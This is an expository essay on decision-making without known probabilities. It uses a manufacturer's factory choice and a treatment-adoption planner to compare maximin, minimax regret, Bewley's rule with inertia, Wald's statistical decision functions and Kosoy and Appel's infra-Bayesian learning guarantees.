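Kaarel's remaining objection was about sequential decisions. Suppose the manufacturer follows maximin with no information about p. He prefers a fair toss between A and B, which has expected payoffs of (2, 2), to either act with a bonus of 0.1 in both states. Someone then picks one of these improved acts at random and offers him a choice between it and the toss. If he always takes the toss, his expected payoffs are (2, 2). If he always took the improved act, they would be (2.1, 2.1). If he had made a plan before the random draw, he would have planned to take the improved act. The complete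 class theorem applies to whole policies, so a maximin agent can rely on it only if he can commit to a policy in advance.

### Preferring an act only when every prior agrees

The rule that DiGiovanni defended has a long history in economics and statistics. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, derives it by dropping completeness and keeping the other main axioms of expected utility, including independence. An agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms has a set of priors P, and prefers act a to act b if and only if

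Σ p(s) × u(a, s) > Σ p(s) × u(b, s) for every p in P.

For the manufacturer, the expected utility of A minus that of B is 6p − 2. This is −1.4 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5, so he prefers neither act. He is not indifferent either, because if he were, any small bonus on A would make him choose it. He prefers A only if it carries a bonus above 1.4 in both states, and B only if it carries a bonus above 1.

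Bewley's ranking has a better claim to be neutral than any criterion considered so far. The benchmark cancels under each prior, and adding a third act never changes how the first two compare. Changing one state's unit of utility leaves the ranking unchanged if the agent adjusts his priors to match, an adjustment that did not work for maxmin expected utility or minimax regret. If one act is better than another under every prior, it also has a higher minimum expected utility and a lower maximum expected regret. Someone who follows either criterion therefore accepts every preference in Bewley's ranking and adds others.

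The ranking still depends on which priors are in the set. If the manufacturer raised his lower limit from 0.1 to 0.35, he would prefer A. If he included every distribution, he would prefer one act to another only if it paid more in every state.

When the ranking doesn't compare two options, the manufacturer still has to choose between them. Bewley therefore assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent keeps to the status quo unless he prefers an alternative. If nobody has planned to change the factory, the manufacturer leaves it alone, but if he had already planned to enlarge it before the option of leaving it alone came up, he enlarges it. He makes opposite choices even though the payoffs and priors are the same in both cases.

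Bewley says that without inertia, choices between incomparable alternatives would be arbitrary. He calls inertia an extra assumption consistent with rationality, and accepts that it would be equally rational to choose a plan incomparable to the initial position.

Inertia does protect an agent from exploitation. Without it, the manufacturer might exchange A for B, since he prefers neither, and then exchange B for A minus 0.5 in both states, for the same reason. He would end up worse off in both states. With inertia, he refuses both exchanges. Inertia also explains why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two people with different single priors can always find a bet that both expect to win. Two people who follow Bewley's rule will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

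But inertia can make an agent miss a sure gain. In the earlier weighted-coin example, an agent who follows Bewley's rule prefers neither the bet on heads nor the bet on tails to keeping his money. If each bet comes as a surprise, he refuses both, although taking both would have earned him 10 cents for certain. If he had foreseen the two offers, he could not have planned to refuse both under Bewley's theory, because accepting both is better under every prior. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues from bets made at different times that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities.

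The status quo is a benchmark, just as the best or worst available payoff is. Suppose we measure each act against the status quo's payoff in each state and choose the act with the smallest worst-case expected shortfall. If the status quo is B, its shortfall is 0 and A's is 1.4 at worst, so the manufacturer keeps B. If the status quo is A, B's shortfall is 1 at worst, so he keeps A. With two acts, this rule is the same as Bewley's rule with inertia.

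The agent also has to decide what the status quo is. Bewley generally identifies it with what the agent was planning to do before a new option arose, rather than with how things stand today. That plan may be a poor starting point. In one of his examples, someone borrows against an uncertain future income without considering that insurance might later become available. When it does, buying it is not an improvement under every prior, so the borrower refuses it. But if the borrower had considered insurance from the start, borrowing slightly more and planning to insure would have been better under every prior, however small the chance of an offer. Bewley defends keeping to imperfect plans mainly because nobody can plan for everything and constant changes of plan are tiresome. These are sensible reasons for inertia in daily life, but they do not make the existing plan a neutral standard for a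 manufacturer who has time to reconsider it.

Bewley's ranking is not the only incomplete one. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020) study agents who rank one act above another only if its worst-case expected utility is higher than the other's best-case expected utility. Such an agent would not prefer A with a bonus of 0.1 to A itself, because the improved act's worst case is 1.4 and A's best case is 2.5. They propose this as a model of people who fail to reason state by state, and it would make poor advice. But an agent who gives up completeness still has to choose which other properties of the ranking to give up.

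### Completing the ranking

Many economists treat the incomplete ranking as the first of two steps. Gilboa calls a decision *objectively rational* if the agent can be convinced that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if she cannot be convinced that it is wrong. His 2014 example is someone who only wants to live as long as possible. The evidence would convince her not to smoke, so avoiding smoking is objectively rational for her. The evidence about mobile phones was inconclusive, so either using one or avoiding one would be subjectively rational.

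Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler applied this idea to sets of priors in 2010. They pair Bewley's ranking, which represents objective rationality, with a complete ranking that the agent uses when forced to choose, as Faro and Lefort (2019) explain in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*. Two conditions connect the rankings. The first is that the complete ranking must respect every objective preference. Under the second, *default to certainty*, the agent takes a sure payoff if she cannot show that an uncertain act is at least as good. Together with some basic conditions, these imply that the complete ranking is maxmin expected utility with the same set of priors as Bewley's ranking.

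Suppose the manufacturer compares each option with a sure payoff of 1.4. B is worth at least 1.5 under every prior, so he can show that B is better than 1.4. A might be worth only 1.3, so he cannot show that A is at least as good as 1.4, and by default he prefers the sure payoff. He therefore ranks B above A and leaves the factory alone.

But this default assumes that the safe option is one with the same payoff in every state. A manufacturer who wanted to limit regret could instead regard an act as safe if it falls short of the best available payoff by the same amount in every state. The best payoffs are 4 and 3, so an act with payoffs of (2.1, 1.1) falls short by 1.9 in both states. He can show that A is better than this act under every prior, but he cannot show that B is at least as good. If he defaults to this act, he ranks A above it and B below it, so he enlarges the factory. Changing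 what counts as safe turns maxmin expected utility into minimax expected regret.

All the following rules respect Bewley's ranking of the manufacturer's two acts, and they divide evenly between A and B.

| Rule | Quantity compared | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility | Lowest expected utility | 1.3 | 1.5 | B |
| Minimax expected regret | Highest expected ex-post regret | 1.8 | 2.0 | A |
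| Expected utility with p = 0.2 | Expected utility | 1.6 | 2.4 | B |
| Expected utility with p = 0.4 | Expected utility | 2.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Inertia with B as the status quo | Lowest expected gain over B | −1.4 | 0 | B |
| Inertia with A as the status quo | Lowest expected gain over A | 0 | −1.0 | A |

Calling a ranking based on a set of priors "objective" may also be an overstatement. In *Decision under Uncertainty*, Hill (2018) explains that, under maxmin expected utility, an agent with a larger set of priors is more averse to uncertainty than one with a smaller set and the same utilities. A wide set may therefore reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as a lack of evidence. This matters when climate experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values, because a set of priors that mixes facts with values no longer keeps those roles separate. The manufacturer's ranking is objective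 only to the extent that the limits of 0.1 and 0.5 reflect evidence rather than his own caution.

Hill also notes that maxmin expected utility keeps completeness and weakens the sure-thing principle, while Bewley's rule keeps the sure-thing principle and weakens completeness. An agent without a prior therefore has to decide which axiom matters less to her. Gilboa suggests that the standard of consistency may be subjective. On his account, a decision is irrational for someone if she would be embarrassed by an analysis of it that she could have done at the time. He has found that students who choose differently when a question is reworded do not try to defend their answers. Few people are embarrassed that they cannot play chess perfectly, so on this account imperfect play is not irrational for most people.

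The economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain sum. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair is just the first with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 removed from both options. When Savage realised this, he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee point out that reversing the first choice would also have restored consistency.

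However, when Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang explained a choice between known and unknown odds to their subjects, the subjects moved towards ambiguity aversion. Gilboa admits that his test of rationality depends on culture and education, and that under it a clever person can be irrational where someone who misses the point is not. The test also gives no reason to consider breaking an axiom worse than inventing a probability. A manufacturer can choose a prior and accept that it is arbitrary if he would be ashamed to violate the sure-thing principle, or reject expected utility if he would be more ashamed to base a factory on a made-up number. If he rejects it, Savage's theorem alone will not convince him that he is wrong.

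## Whether data and past performance can choose the criterion

The axioms don't settle which criterion the manufacturer should use, but he might hope that evidence will. He could ask which criterion makes better use of data, or which has led to better results in the past. Either way, he needs a method of scoring decisions that depend on data, and Wald devised the standard one.

### Scoring a rule for using data

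A *statistical decision function* is a rule that assigns an act to every dataset the agent might see. The agent chooses the rule before seeing any data. In each state, the rule's score is its average payoff over the samples that state could produce. Each rule therefore has one score per state, like an act in a payoff table, so the agent can apply maximin or minimax regret to rules as it would to acts. *Econometrics For Decision Making* points out that a rule need not draw any conclusion about which state is true. Choosing the same act whatever the data show also counts as a rule.

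Suppose an existing treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one cures an unknown proportion p, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A planner will observe one patient on the new treatment and then choose a treatment for everyone else. Her payoff is the proportion of those people who recover.

| Rule | Average payoff | Lowest average payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
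| Always adopt | p | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adopt if the patient recovers | p × p + (1 − p) × 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| Adopt if the patient does not recover | (1 − p) × p + p × 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The planner's regret in a state is the probability that she chooses the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse it is. Suppose she adopts only if the patient recovers. When p is 1/4, she chooses the worse treatment a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 each time, so her regret is 0.0625. Her regret is also 0.0625 when p is 3/4, and it is no higher at any other value of p.

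Minimax regret selects the rule that responds to the patient, but maximin selects "never adopt", because it guarantees 0.5 and the responsive rule can fall to 0.4375. More patients would not change the maximin choice, because any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment has an average payoff below 0.5 for some value of p below 1/2. A maximin planner therefore keeps the old treatment even if all of a thousand patients recover on the new one.

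### Whether ignoring the data is a mistake

In trials that divide patients evenly between two treatments, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher success rate, while maximin ignores the trial data. Savage had results like this in mind when he called maximin ultrapessimistic. Manski quotes the charge in *Econometrics For Decision Making* and treats it as a practical reason to judge rules by their maximum regret.

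A defender of maximin can reply that the planner is right to ignore the data, given her aim. She wants the highest guaranteed average payoff, and "never adopt" already guarantees 0.5, which no use of the data can improve on.

The reply is sound, but it shows how demanding the aim is. Suppose the planner observes ten patients and adopts the new treatment only if all ten recover. Her lowest average payoff is then about 0.49998, and if the new treatment cures everyone, her payoff is 1 instead of 0.5. To reject this rule, she must believe that no improvement elsewhere could make up for a loss of 0.00002 in her lowest average payoff. Few people would agree on reflection. This is a good reason to reject maximin here, but it rests on a judgement about which losses are worth risking, not on the trial results.

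The objection also assumes that the planner still counts every value of p after seeing the data. *Econometrics For Decision Making* describes an alternative in which she uses the data to estimate a set of states, then applies her criterion as if the truth lay within it. If all ten patients recover, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound for p is 0.74, so even a maximin planner adopts. However, she has to choose a confidence level. She needs five recoveries in a row to adopt at 95 per cent and seven at 99 per cent.

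The minimax-regret choice does not always depend on the data either. Manski cites a result of Stoye's for patients who differ in some continuous characteristic, where the effect of treatment could vary with that characteristic in any way. Because nobody in the trial exactly matches a future patient, the minimax-regret choice does not depend on the trial's results at all. Lim and Park describe a planner with two studies of a policy, one of which comes from a population more like her own. Under certain conditions, her minimax-regret choice depends only on the more similar study, even if its estimate is only slightly below zero and the other study's is strongly positive.

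### Wanting to change the plan

Suppose the planner intends to adopt the new treatment if the patient recovers, and the patient does. If she now applies minimax regret afresh to every value of p that is still possible, the recovery has ruled out only p = 0. Adopting could cost her almost 0.5, and so could keeping the old treatment, so the criterion no longer favours adopting. A thousand recoveries would make no difference. In this example, minimax regret uses the data better than maximin does only if the planner can commit herself beforehand or has some other way to learn. Keeping forgone options in the comparison would not help, because she has lost none. (Infra-Bayesian theory, discussed below, has an update rule designed to keep such plans intact.)

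Lim and Park ask what the planner would have to believe after seeing the data to want to follow her plan. When Nature can choose a probability distribution over the states in the game described earlier, its equilibrium choice is called a *least favourable prior*. If such an equilibrium exists, the minimax rule maximises expected utility under this prior. This holds whether the planner started from payoffs or from regrets, because under a single distribution the expected benchmark is the same for every act. The act her plan prescribes after she sees the data is therefore the best one under the updated prior.

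In the one-patient example, the least favourable prior for regret gives equal probability to p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. If the patient recovers, the probability that p = 3/4 rises to 0.75 and the expected value of p rises to 0.625, so adopting the new treatment is best. If the patient does not recover, the expected value falls to 0.375 and the old treatment is best. One least favourable prior for maximin puts all the probability on p = 1/4, so no data can change it.

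The least favourable prior for regret also depends on the rules available, which depend on how many patients the planner will observe. With no patients, it puts equal weight on p = 0 and p = 1. With three, the two values are about 0.32 and 0.68, and with a hundred they are about 0.46 and 0.54. A sensible opinion of a treatment would not change with the number of patients someone was about to observe, so this prior, like the manufacturer's prior of 1/3, gives no independent reason for the choice.

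Even after updating, a least favourable prior can be far from what the data suggest. Lim and Park develop an example of Stoye's in which a coin toss assigns each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments. By chance, 1,000 receive the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 100 receive the new one and 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule counts each recovery with the new treatment and each non-recovery with the old one in favour of the new, for a total of 99 + 450 = 549. The other 551 results count in favour of the old treatment, so the planner keeps it, even though 55 per cent of patients recovered with the old treatment and 99 per cent with the new one.

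Every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. Lim and Park conclude that a planner who saw these results would have good reason to abandon her rule.

A defender of the rule could object that a fair coin would essentially never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. Wald's method scores a rule by its average over samples, and a bad choice in a sample that almost never occurs hardly affects the average. But much milder cases arise in real data. Lim and Park use an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told some men how many others supported women working outside the home, and then offered all the men a chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up, as did 1 of the 16 others.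 A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours giving the information, while minimax regret favours withholding it. Lim and Park examined a large number of overlapping subgroups and found this kind of disagreement in 18, in 16 of them only at the 10 per cent level.

They propose criteria that give the planner no reason to depart from her plan. She assigns a probability μ(z) to each possible set of data z. For each z, she also specifies a set Q(z) of distributions over the states, which she will use if she sees that data. In the regret version, she chooses the rule that minimises

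Σ μ(z) × (the highest expected regret, over Q(z), of the act the rule prescribes after z).

Each set of data contributes its own term to the sum, so if she can combine acts freely into a plan, the best plan pairs each set of data with the act she will consider best after seeing it.

In return, she has to supply probabilities for the data. Lim and Park argue that a researcher may know roughly what results to expect from a study without having a prior over every state. That may be true of a familiar kind of study, but in the one-patient example the probability of the data is the probability that the patient recovers, which the planner was supposed not to know. If every rule is available to her, these probabilities don't affect what she does after seeing the data. Her choice then depends on Q(z), which could be a confidence region. With symmetric confidence intervals around the difference in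 success rates, she picks the treatment with the higher observed rate, which in the 1,100-patient case is the new one. She also gives up the guarantee that minimax regret offered before the trial, that her plan would have the smallest possible maximum regret.

Consistency of this kind does not decide between maximin and minimax regret, because Lim and Park define a version of each under which the planner will not want to change her plan. Suppose three patients out of three recover, and the planner treats every p above the 95 per cent lower bound of 0.37 as possible. The maximin version keeps the old treatment, because 0.37 is below 0.5. The regret version adopts the new one, because the maximum regret is 0.13 from adopting it and 0.5 from keeping the old one.

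Statisticians disagree about whether a plan made in advance should still be followed once the data are in. Manski reports that James Berger considered it simply correct to condition on what one has observed, and found Wald's approach "rather bizarre" from that perspective. Manski answers that someone designing a trial has to compare rules before there are any data, and that conditioning in Berger's way requires a prior that many planners cannot honestly supply. A regulator that has published its approval rule also has a reason to stick to it, but a doctor who can see the results and has promised nothing has no such reason.

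### Keeping score

The planner could set these arguments aside and choose the criterion with the best record, but she would first have to decide how to score that record. Suppose nine patients receive the new treatment, and there are three possible rules for deciding whether to adopt it. The first never adopts it. The second adopts it only if a conventional test at the 5 per cent level shows that it is better, which requires at least eight recoveries. The third adopts it if a majority recover.

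| Rule | Lowest average payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adopt after at least 8 recoveries | 0.4995 | 0.18 |
| Adopt after at least 5 recoveries | 0.473 | 0.03 |

The ranking of the rules reverses when they are scored by highest regret instead of lowest average payoff. Manski and Tetenov found that choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in a trial comes much closer to the optimum than common tests do. Here "closer to the optimum" means lower maximum regret, so the finding is useful to planners who want to limit regret but could not persuade a maximin planner. *Econometrics For Decision Making* treats the criterion as something the planner brings to the theory, like her choice of what counts as welfare. Manski elsewhere cites a similar view attributed to the sociologist Max Weber, that science can assess the means to a goal and the consequences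 of an action but cannot choose the goal.

She cannot always find a method that scores well on several measures at once. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) studies algorithms that make a long series of decisions, and proves that none can both bring regret per round to zero and keep its cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (2015) notes that this conflict arises even when the choices lie on a line and costs are linear, and that engineers may want both guarantees, since low regret shows an improvement over a fixed policy and a low cost ratio shows that the algorithm is near-optimal. One algorithm in *A Tale of Two Metrics* allows a compromise, but someone still has to choose its setting. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, it can keep total regret to about 1,000 with a cost ratio of 11, or to about 100 with a ratio of 101.

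A hospital could try to choose a rule by counting recoveries, without first choosing a criterion. Suppose it has tried 100 new treatments, some curing 75 per cent of patients and the rest 25 per cent, and has recorded how each rule would have done. Adopting a treatment after one recovery gives an average recovery rate of 0.6875 if the treatment is good and 0.4375 if it is bad. This rule therefore does better than "never adopt" if more than a quarter of new treatments are good, and worse if fewer are. A hospital that knows this proportion, and expects the next treatment to resemble the earlier ones, has a probability that it will be good. The hospital then faces risk in Knight's sense and can maximise expected utility. If it doubts the resemblance, the count doesn't show which rule will do better next time.

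The main difficulty is often knowing whether the past resembles the future. In an example that *Econometrics For Decision Making* takes from Utah, judges confined 11 per cent of a group of juvenile offenders, and 23 per cent of those confined avoided a new offence for two years. Of the 89 per cent whom judges did not confine, 41 per cent avoided one. A state that wanted one policy for everybody and chose it by past success would confine nobody. This would be right if judges had sentenced at random, but they may have confined the offenders most likely to reoffend.

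Without assumptions about how judges chose, the success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 92 per cent if the state confined every offender, and from 36 to 47 per cent if it confined none. Maximin selects no confinement. If the state has to treat all offenders alike, minimax regret selects confinement for all, because its highest regret is 0.45, compared with 0.55 for no confinement. Both criteria use the same data, and more data of this kind would not make them agree.

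### What success can decide

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that this problem is general. They work on AI safety and are interested in decisions about the distant future, where nobody can observe the final results. They consider several meanings of the common advice to adopt whichever beliefs and decision rules "win", and find that each one either permits a very wide range of behaviour or relies on assumptions that winning cannot justify.

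Avoiding dominated strategies leaves many policies open. Guarantees that regret will shrink over time apply to agents who can try again indefinitely and see how they did, not to someone making an irreversible choice. A good record is evidence about the future only if whatever produced the success is still at work. If we believe this because such beliefs have been reliable before, the same question arises about that record. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification has to end in principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, that people accept for reasons other than past performance. One reader objected that nobody claims that avoiding dominated strategies settles every question. That may be so, but the essay also covers appeals to long-run performance and past success, and it is harder to argue that nobody makes those.

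The best reply comes from philosophers who think results should come before axioms. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares a decision theorist, who imagines experiments and looks at how people fare in them, to a scientist testing medicines. In one of his examples, from Thomas Schelling, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Choosing at random, as standard game theory recommends, wins half the time. Most people say heads and win more often. These results show that the standard advice is poor, even though the better strategy is hard to derive from axioms.

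Experiments work well here because winning the prize is the one obvious measure of success. Greene also discusses a case where people disagree about what to test. A psychologist who is very good at predicting choices offers you $1,000. Last Friday he put $1 million in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. An experiment that compares the two acts while holding the deposit fixed shows that accepting always leaves people $1,000 richer. An experiment that compares people who follow different decision theories shows that those whose theory implies that they should refuse tend to get $1 million, while the others tend to get $1,000. So the better choice depends on whether the experiment tests acts or theories.

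The method also takes the agent's values and probabilities as given. Greene proposes building an imaginary situation that matches the agent's probabilities and working out the average result. A planner without a single probability distribution has nothing for the experiment to match. She could run it separately for each value of p, but that would only reproduce the table of average payoffs, and she would still have to decide how to compare one value of p with another. Greene's approach is a strong reply to anyone who would keep a theory regardless of its results, but it doesn't give the planner a way to choose between maximin and minimax regret.

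Performance can still eliminate some rules. Adopting the new treatment only if the patient does *not* recover is worse than deciding by a coin toss. It averages 0.3125 against the coin toss's 0.375 if p is 1/4, and 0.5625 against 0.625 if p is 3/4. The coin toss is better at every value of p except 1/2, where the two are equal, so a planner can reject the rule without a prior or a benchmark. The other three rules in the one-patient table cannot be rejected this way. "Never adopt" is best whenever p is below 1/2, "always adopt" is best whenever p is above it, and no other rule, randomised or not, does at least as well as "adopt if the patient recovers" at every value of p.

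## Infra-Bayesian agents and the claim that worst-case choice is natural

We cannot choose between maximin and minimax regret by looking at past results, but someone designing a learning agent can also compare what each rule guarantees in advance. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, have developed since 2020. It builds maximin into the agent largely to obtain such guarantees.

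The theory starts from a weakness of ordinary Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to everything the agent might observe, and its predictions become accurate if one of these hypotheses is true. But the world is too complicated for a computer to work with a true hypothesis about it, partly because the world contains the computer itself and other agents like it. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a Bayesian agent is therefore falsely certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

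An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 leaves the odd-numbered bits open. Kosoy and Appel represent it by the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0. The agent has ordinary probabilities for its hypotheses but assumes the worst within each one. If hypothesis i has probability w_i and set of distributions P_i, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

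Σ w_i × (the lowest expected utility of a over P_i).

Suppose the manufacturer has two hypotheses about demand. Under the first, demand grows with probability 0.4, as it has in the past. Under the second, his rivals can influence demand, and the probability of growth could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Enlarging the factory (A) is worth 2.2 under the first hypothesis and at least 1.3 under the second. Leaving it alone (B) is worth 1.8 under the first and at least 1.5 under the second. He therefore enlarges the factory if he gives the first hypothesis a probability above 1/3. At a probability of 1/2, he chooses as if he had a single set of priors in which growth has a probability between 0.25 and 0.45. The rule is thus maxmin expected utility with a set of priors built from several hypotheses.

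This makes the agent less pessimistic than the word "maximin" suggests. A hypothesis under which the factory burns down whatever he does adds the same amount to the value of A and B, so it cannot affect his choice. A disaster affects his choice only if some act would soften it, and then only in proportion to the hypothesis's probability. Kosoy describes the agent as assuming the worst only about what it cannot know. But someone still has to supply the hypotheses and their probabilities, and decide how much each hypothesis leaves unspecified.

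### Keeping a plan after learning something

The agent also needs a way to update its beliefs. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then using maximin again, can make the agent abandon its plan. The manufacturer abandoned his under maximin when there was an even chance that the government would take his factory and pay him compensation worth 10 if demand grew and 0 if it stayed flat. He planned to leave the factory alone (B), then switched to enlarging it (A) once he learned he would keep it.

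Kosoy and Appel prevent the switch by replacing each probability distribution with a pair (m, b). The *measure* m is what remains of the distribution after the agent removes everything its observations have ruled out. The agent does not rescale m to total 1, so m's total is the probability of those observations under the original distribution. The *offset* b is the expected payoff from the possibilities the agent has ruled out. An act's value under the pair is its expected payoff under m, plus b.

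| State | Total of m | b | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7 | 0.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Demand stays flat | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 + 0 = 1.5 |

These are the expected payoffs he had when he made his plan, so he still chooses B. If he kept m and dropped b, A's lowest value would be 0.5 and B's would be 0, so he would switch to A. In the last step of the update, the agent rescales the pairs so that a payoff of 0 in every state is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every state is worth 1. Here this doubles the numbers in the table. The offset then works like a bonus of 10 paid only if demand grows, which affects maximin but not minimax regret.

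The measure m also helps an agent keep to its plan. The planner intended to adopt a new treatment if one patient recovered on it, but when she applied minimax regret afresh after the recovery, she no longer had a reason to adopt it. With m, a mistake she makes after the recovery counts for only p times its size, where p is the probability of recovery. She then adds the regret she had expected from the case where the patient did not recover. Her highest total is 0.0625 if she adopts the treatment and 0.5 if she does not, so she adopts it as planned.

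The update rule makes the agent consistent, but that does not show that the plan was worth keeping. The manufacturer leaves his factory alone because of compensation that he now knows he will not get. Kosoy wants consistency because learning guarantees evaluate a policy by the agent's initial beliefs, so an algorithm built to meet them should keep using those beliefs to evaluate policies. This is a good reason for a designer who has to fix the policy before the agent starts, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to care about the compensation once the danger has passed.

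### Whether anything forces the worst case

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the theory promising but saw nothing in it that forces an agent to assume the worst. He suspected that best-case reasoning would produce the same results if other parts of the theory changed to match. He also doubted that risk aversion justifies assuming the worst, since people's risk aversion looks quite different from considering only the worst case.

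The theory's treatment of prediction problems supports him. Suppose a predictor, like the psychologist in Greene's example, puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box containing $1. An infra-Bayesian agent treats the prediction as unknown and pretends that a wrong prediction would bring it an infinite payoff. Its worst case is then always a correct prediction, which gives it $10 for taking only the closed box and $1 for taking both, so it takes only the closed box. An agent that assumes the best and imagines an infinite loss if the prediction is wrong makes the same choice, because its best case is also a correct prediction. Kosoy agreed that the two versions behave alike here.

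Kosoy defended maximin on the grounds that it yields guarantees. If the agent can learn a class of hypotheses and one of them is true, then in the long run it gets at least the expected utility that the true hypothesis allows it to secure. Best-case reasoning offers no similar guarantee, because the agent can't count on getting the payoff it would get if everything went well.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a precise form of this guarantee for an agent that acts T times. For a hypothesis M that is true of the environment, they define regret as the largest possible value of

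T × (the highest expected payoff that a single action can secure under M) − (the agent's expected total payoff),

where the environment may do anything M permits, including reacting to what the agent has done. This differs from external regret and policy regret, because it compares the agent with someone who knows M but not what the environment will do within it. Appel and Kosoy chose this target partly because in some problems regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

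Suppose the manufacturer could choose again every year for 100 years, and his only hypothesis was that the probability of growth is between 0.1 and 0.5. B guarantees 1.5 a year, so he would have no regret in this sense if he earned 150. If the probability was 0.5 every year, A would have earned 250. Suppose he also had the hypothesis that the probability is at least 0.5. Under that hypothesis A guarantees 2.5 a year, so an agent with low regret for every true hypothesis would have to earn almost 250. Such an agent can take advantage of a favorable environment, but only if one of its hypotheses describes what makes the environment favorable.

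Such learners exist, at least in simple settings. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave regret bounds for problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each option. It left open when an algorithm could achieve low regret efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) found a special case with an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly with the square root of T. It also showed that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

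Kosoy also cited an unpublished theorem that almost any guarantee can be written in infra-Bayesian form. The theorem concerns a series of increasingly strict requirements, each of which sets a minimum expected utility for every possible environment. Under mild assumptions, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which maximin selects the policy that meets the strictest requirement that can be met.

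This result is too general to show which guarantee an agent should want. For the manufacturer, one such series requires a payoff of at least 4 − k if demand grows and 3 − k if it stays flat, and becomes stricter as k falls. A meets the requirement down to k = 2 and B only down to k = 4, so he chooses A. But 4 and 3 are the best payoffs available in the two states, so the smallest k for which an option meets the requirement is its highest regret. Minimax regret therefore also provides a guarantee, as does any criterion that limits the largest shortfall from a fixed benchmark. The theorem, if correct, shows that the infra-Bayesian framework can express all of these guarantees.

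Wanting a guarantee is also a value judgement, and close to the one that maximin contains. Kosoy's argument gives a reason to choose by the worst case rather than the best to anyone who has a use for guarantees, such as an engineer who must certify that a system will perform to some standard. Someone who has no use for them can accept the mathematics and still prefer to gamble on a higher payoff.

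### Turning regret into maximin

Kosoy considered minimax regret a tempting alternative, but remarked that it reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the manufacturer's example, subtracting the best payoff in each state turns A = (4, 1) into (0, −2) and B = (0, 3) into (−4, 0). The lowest payoffs are now −2 and −4, so maximin selects A. Each new payoff is the negative of the regret, so maximin on the new payoffs always agrees with minimax regret on the original ones.

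In the infra-Bayesian version, the subtracted amounts become offsets, which makes the benchmark part of the hypothesis instead of the criterion. Offsets in the pairs cannot be negative, so we add 4 to both, which leaves an offset of 0 if demand grows and 1 if it stays flat. A is then worth (4, 2) and B is worth (0, 4), so maximin again selects A.

But the manufacturer's hypothesis is supposed to describe demand, and nothing he knows about demand supports adding 1 to his payoffs when it is flat. The offset comes from the payoffs on his menu. If he can also lease out the building, with payoffs of (−5, 8), the best payoffs become 4 and 8, and the offsets have to change to 4 and 0. A is then worth (8, 1), B (4, 3) and the lease (−1, 8), so maximin selects B. Minimax regret also switched from A to B when the lease became available. The reduction therefore keeps minimax regret's dependence on the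 menu but moves it into the agent's hypothesis.

The reduction also doesn't show that maximin is the more basic rule, because we can turn maximin into minimax regret. Suppose the manufacturer measures regret against an imaginary act that pays 4 in both states. A's highest regret is then 3 and B's is 4, and in general an act's highest regret is 4 minus its lowest payoff. Minimax regret therefore ranks his acts in the same order as maximin. This time we change the list of acts he compares them with.

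### Mixing in the best case

Kosoy has made a similar argument about the Hurwicz criterion. Let t be the weight on an act's lowest expected utility over a set of priors, and 1 − t the weight on its highest. Kosoy shows that maximin with a different set of priors selects an act that is also best under the Hurwicz criterion. The construction starts with the act that the Hurwicz criterion selects and the prior in the original set that is most favourable to that act. Mixing every prior in the original set with this favourable prior, which gets a weight of 1 − t, produces the new set.

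Suppose the manufacturer puts the probability of growth between 0.1 and 0.5, can sell the factory for a sure 2, and sets t at 1/2. The Hurwicz scores are 1.9 for A, 2.1 for B and 2 for the sale, so he chooses B. B does best under the prior that gives growth a probability of 0.1. Mixing this prior equally with each of his priors gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. Over this range the lowest expected utilities are 1.3 for A, 2.1 for B and 2 for the sale, so maximin also selects B.

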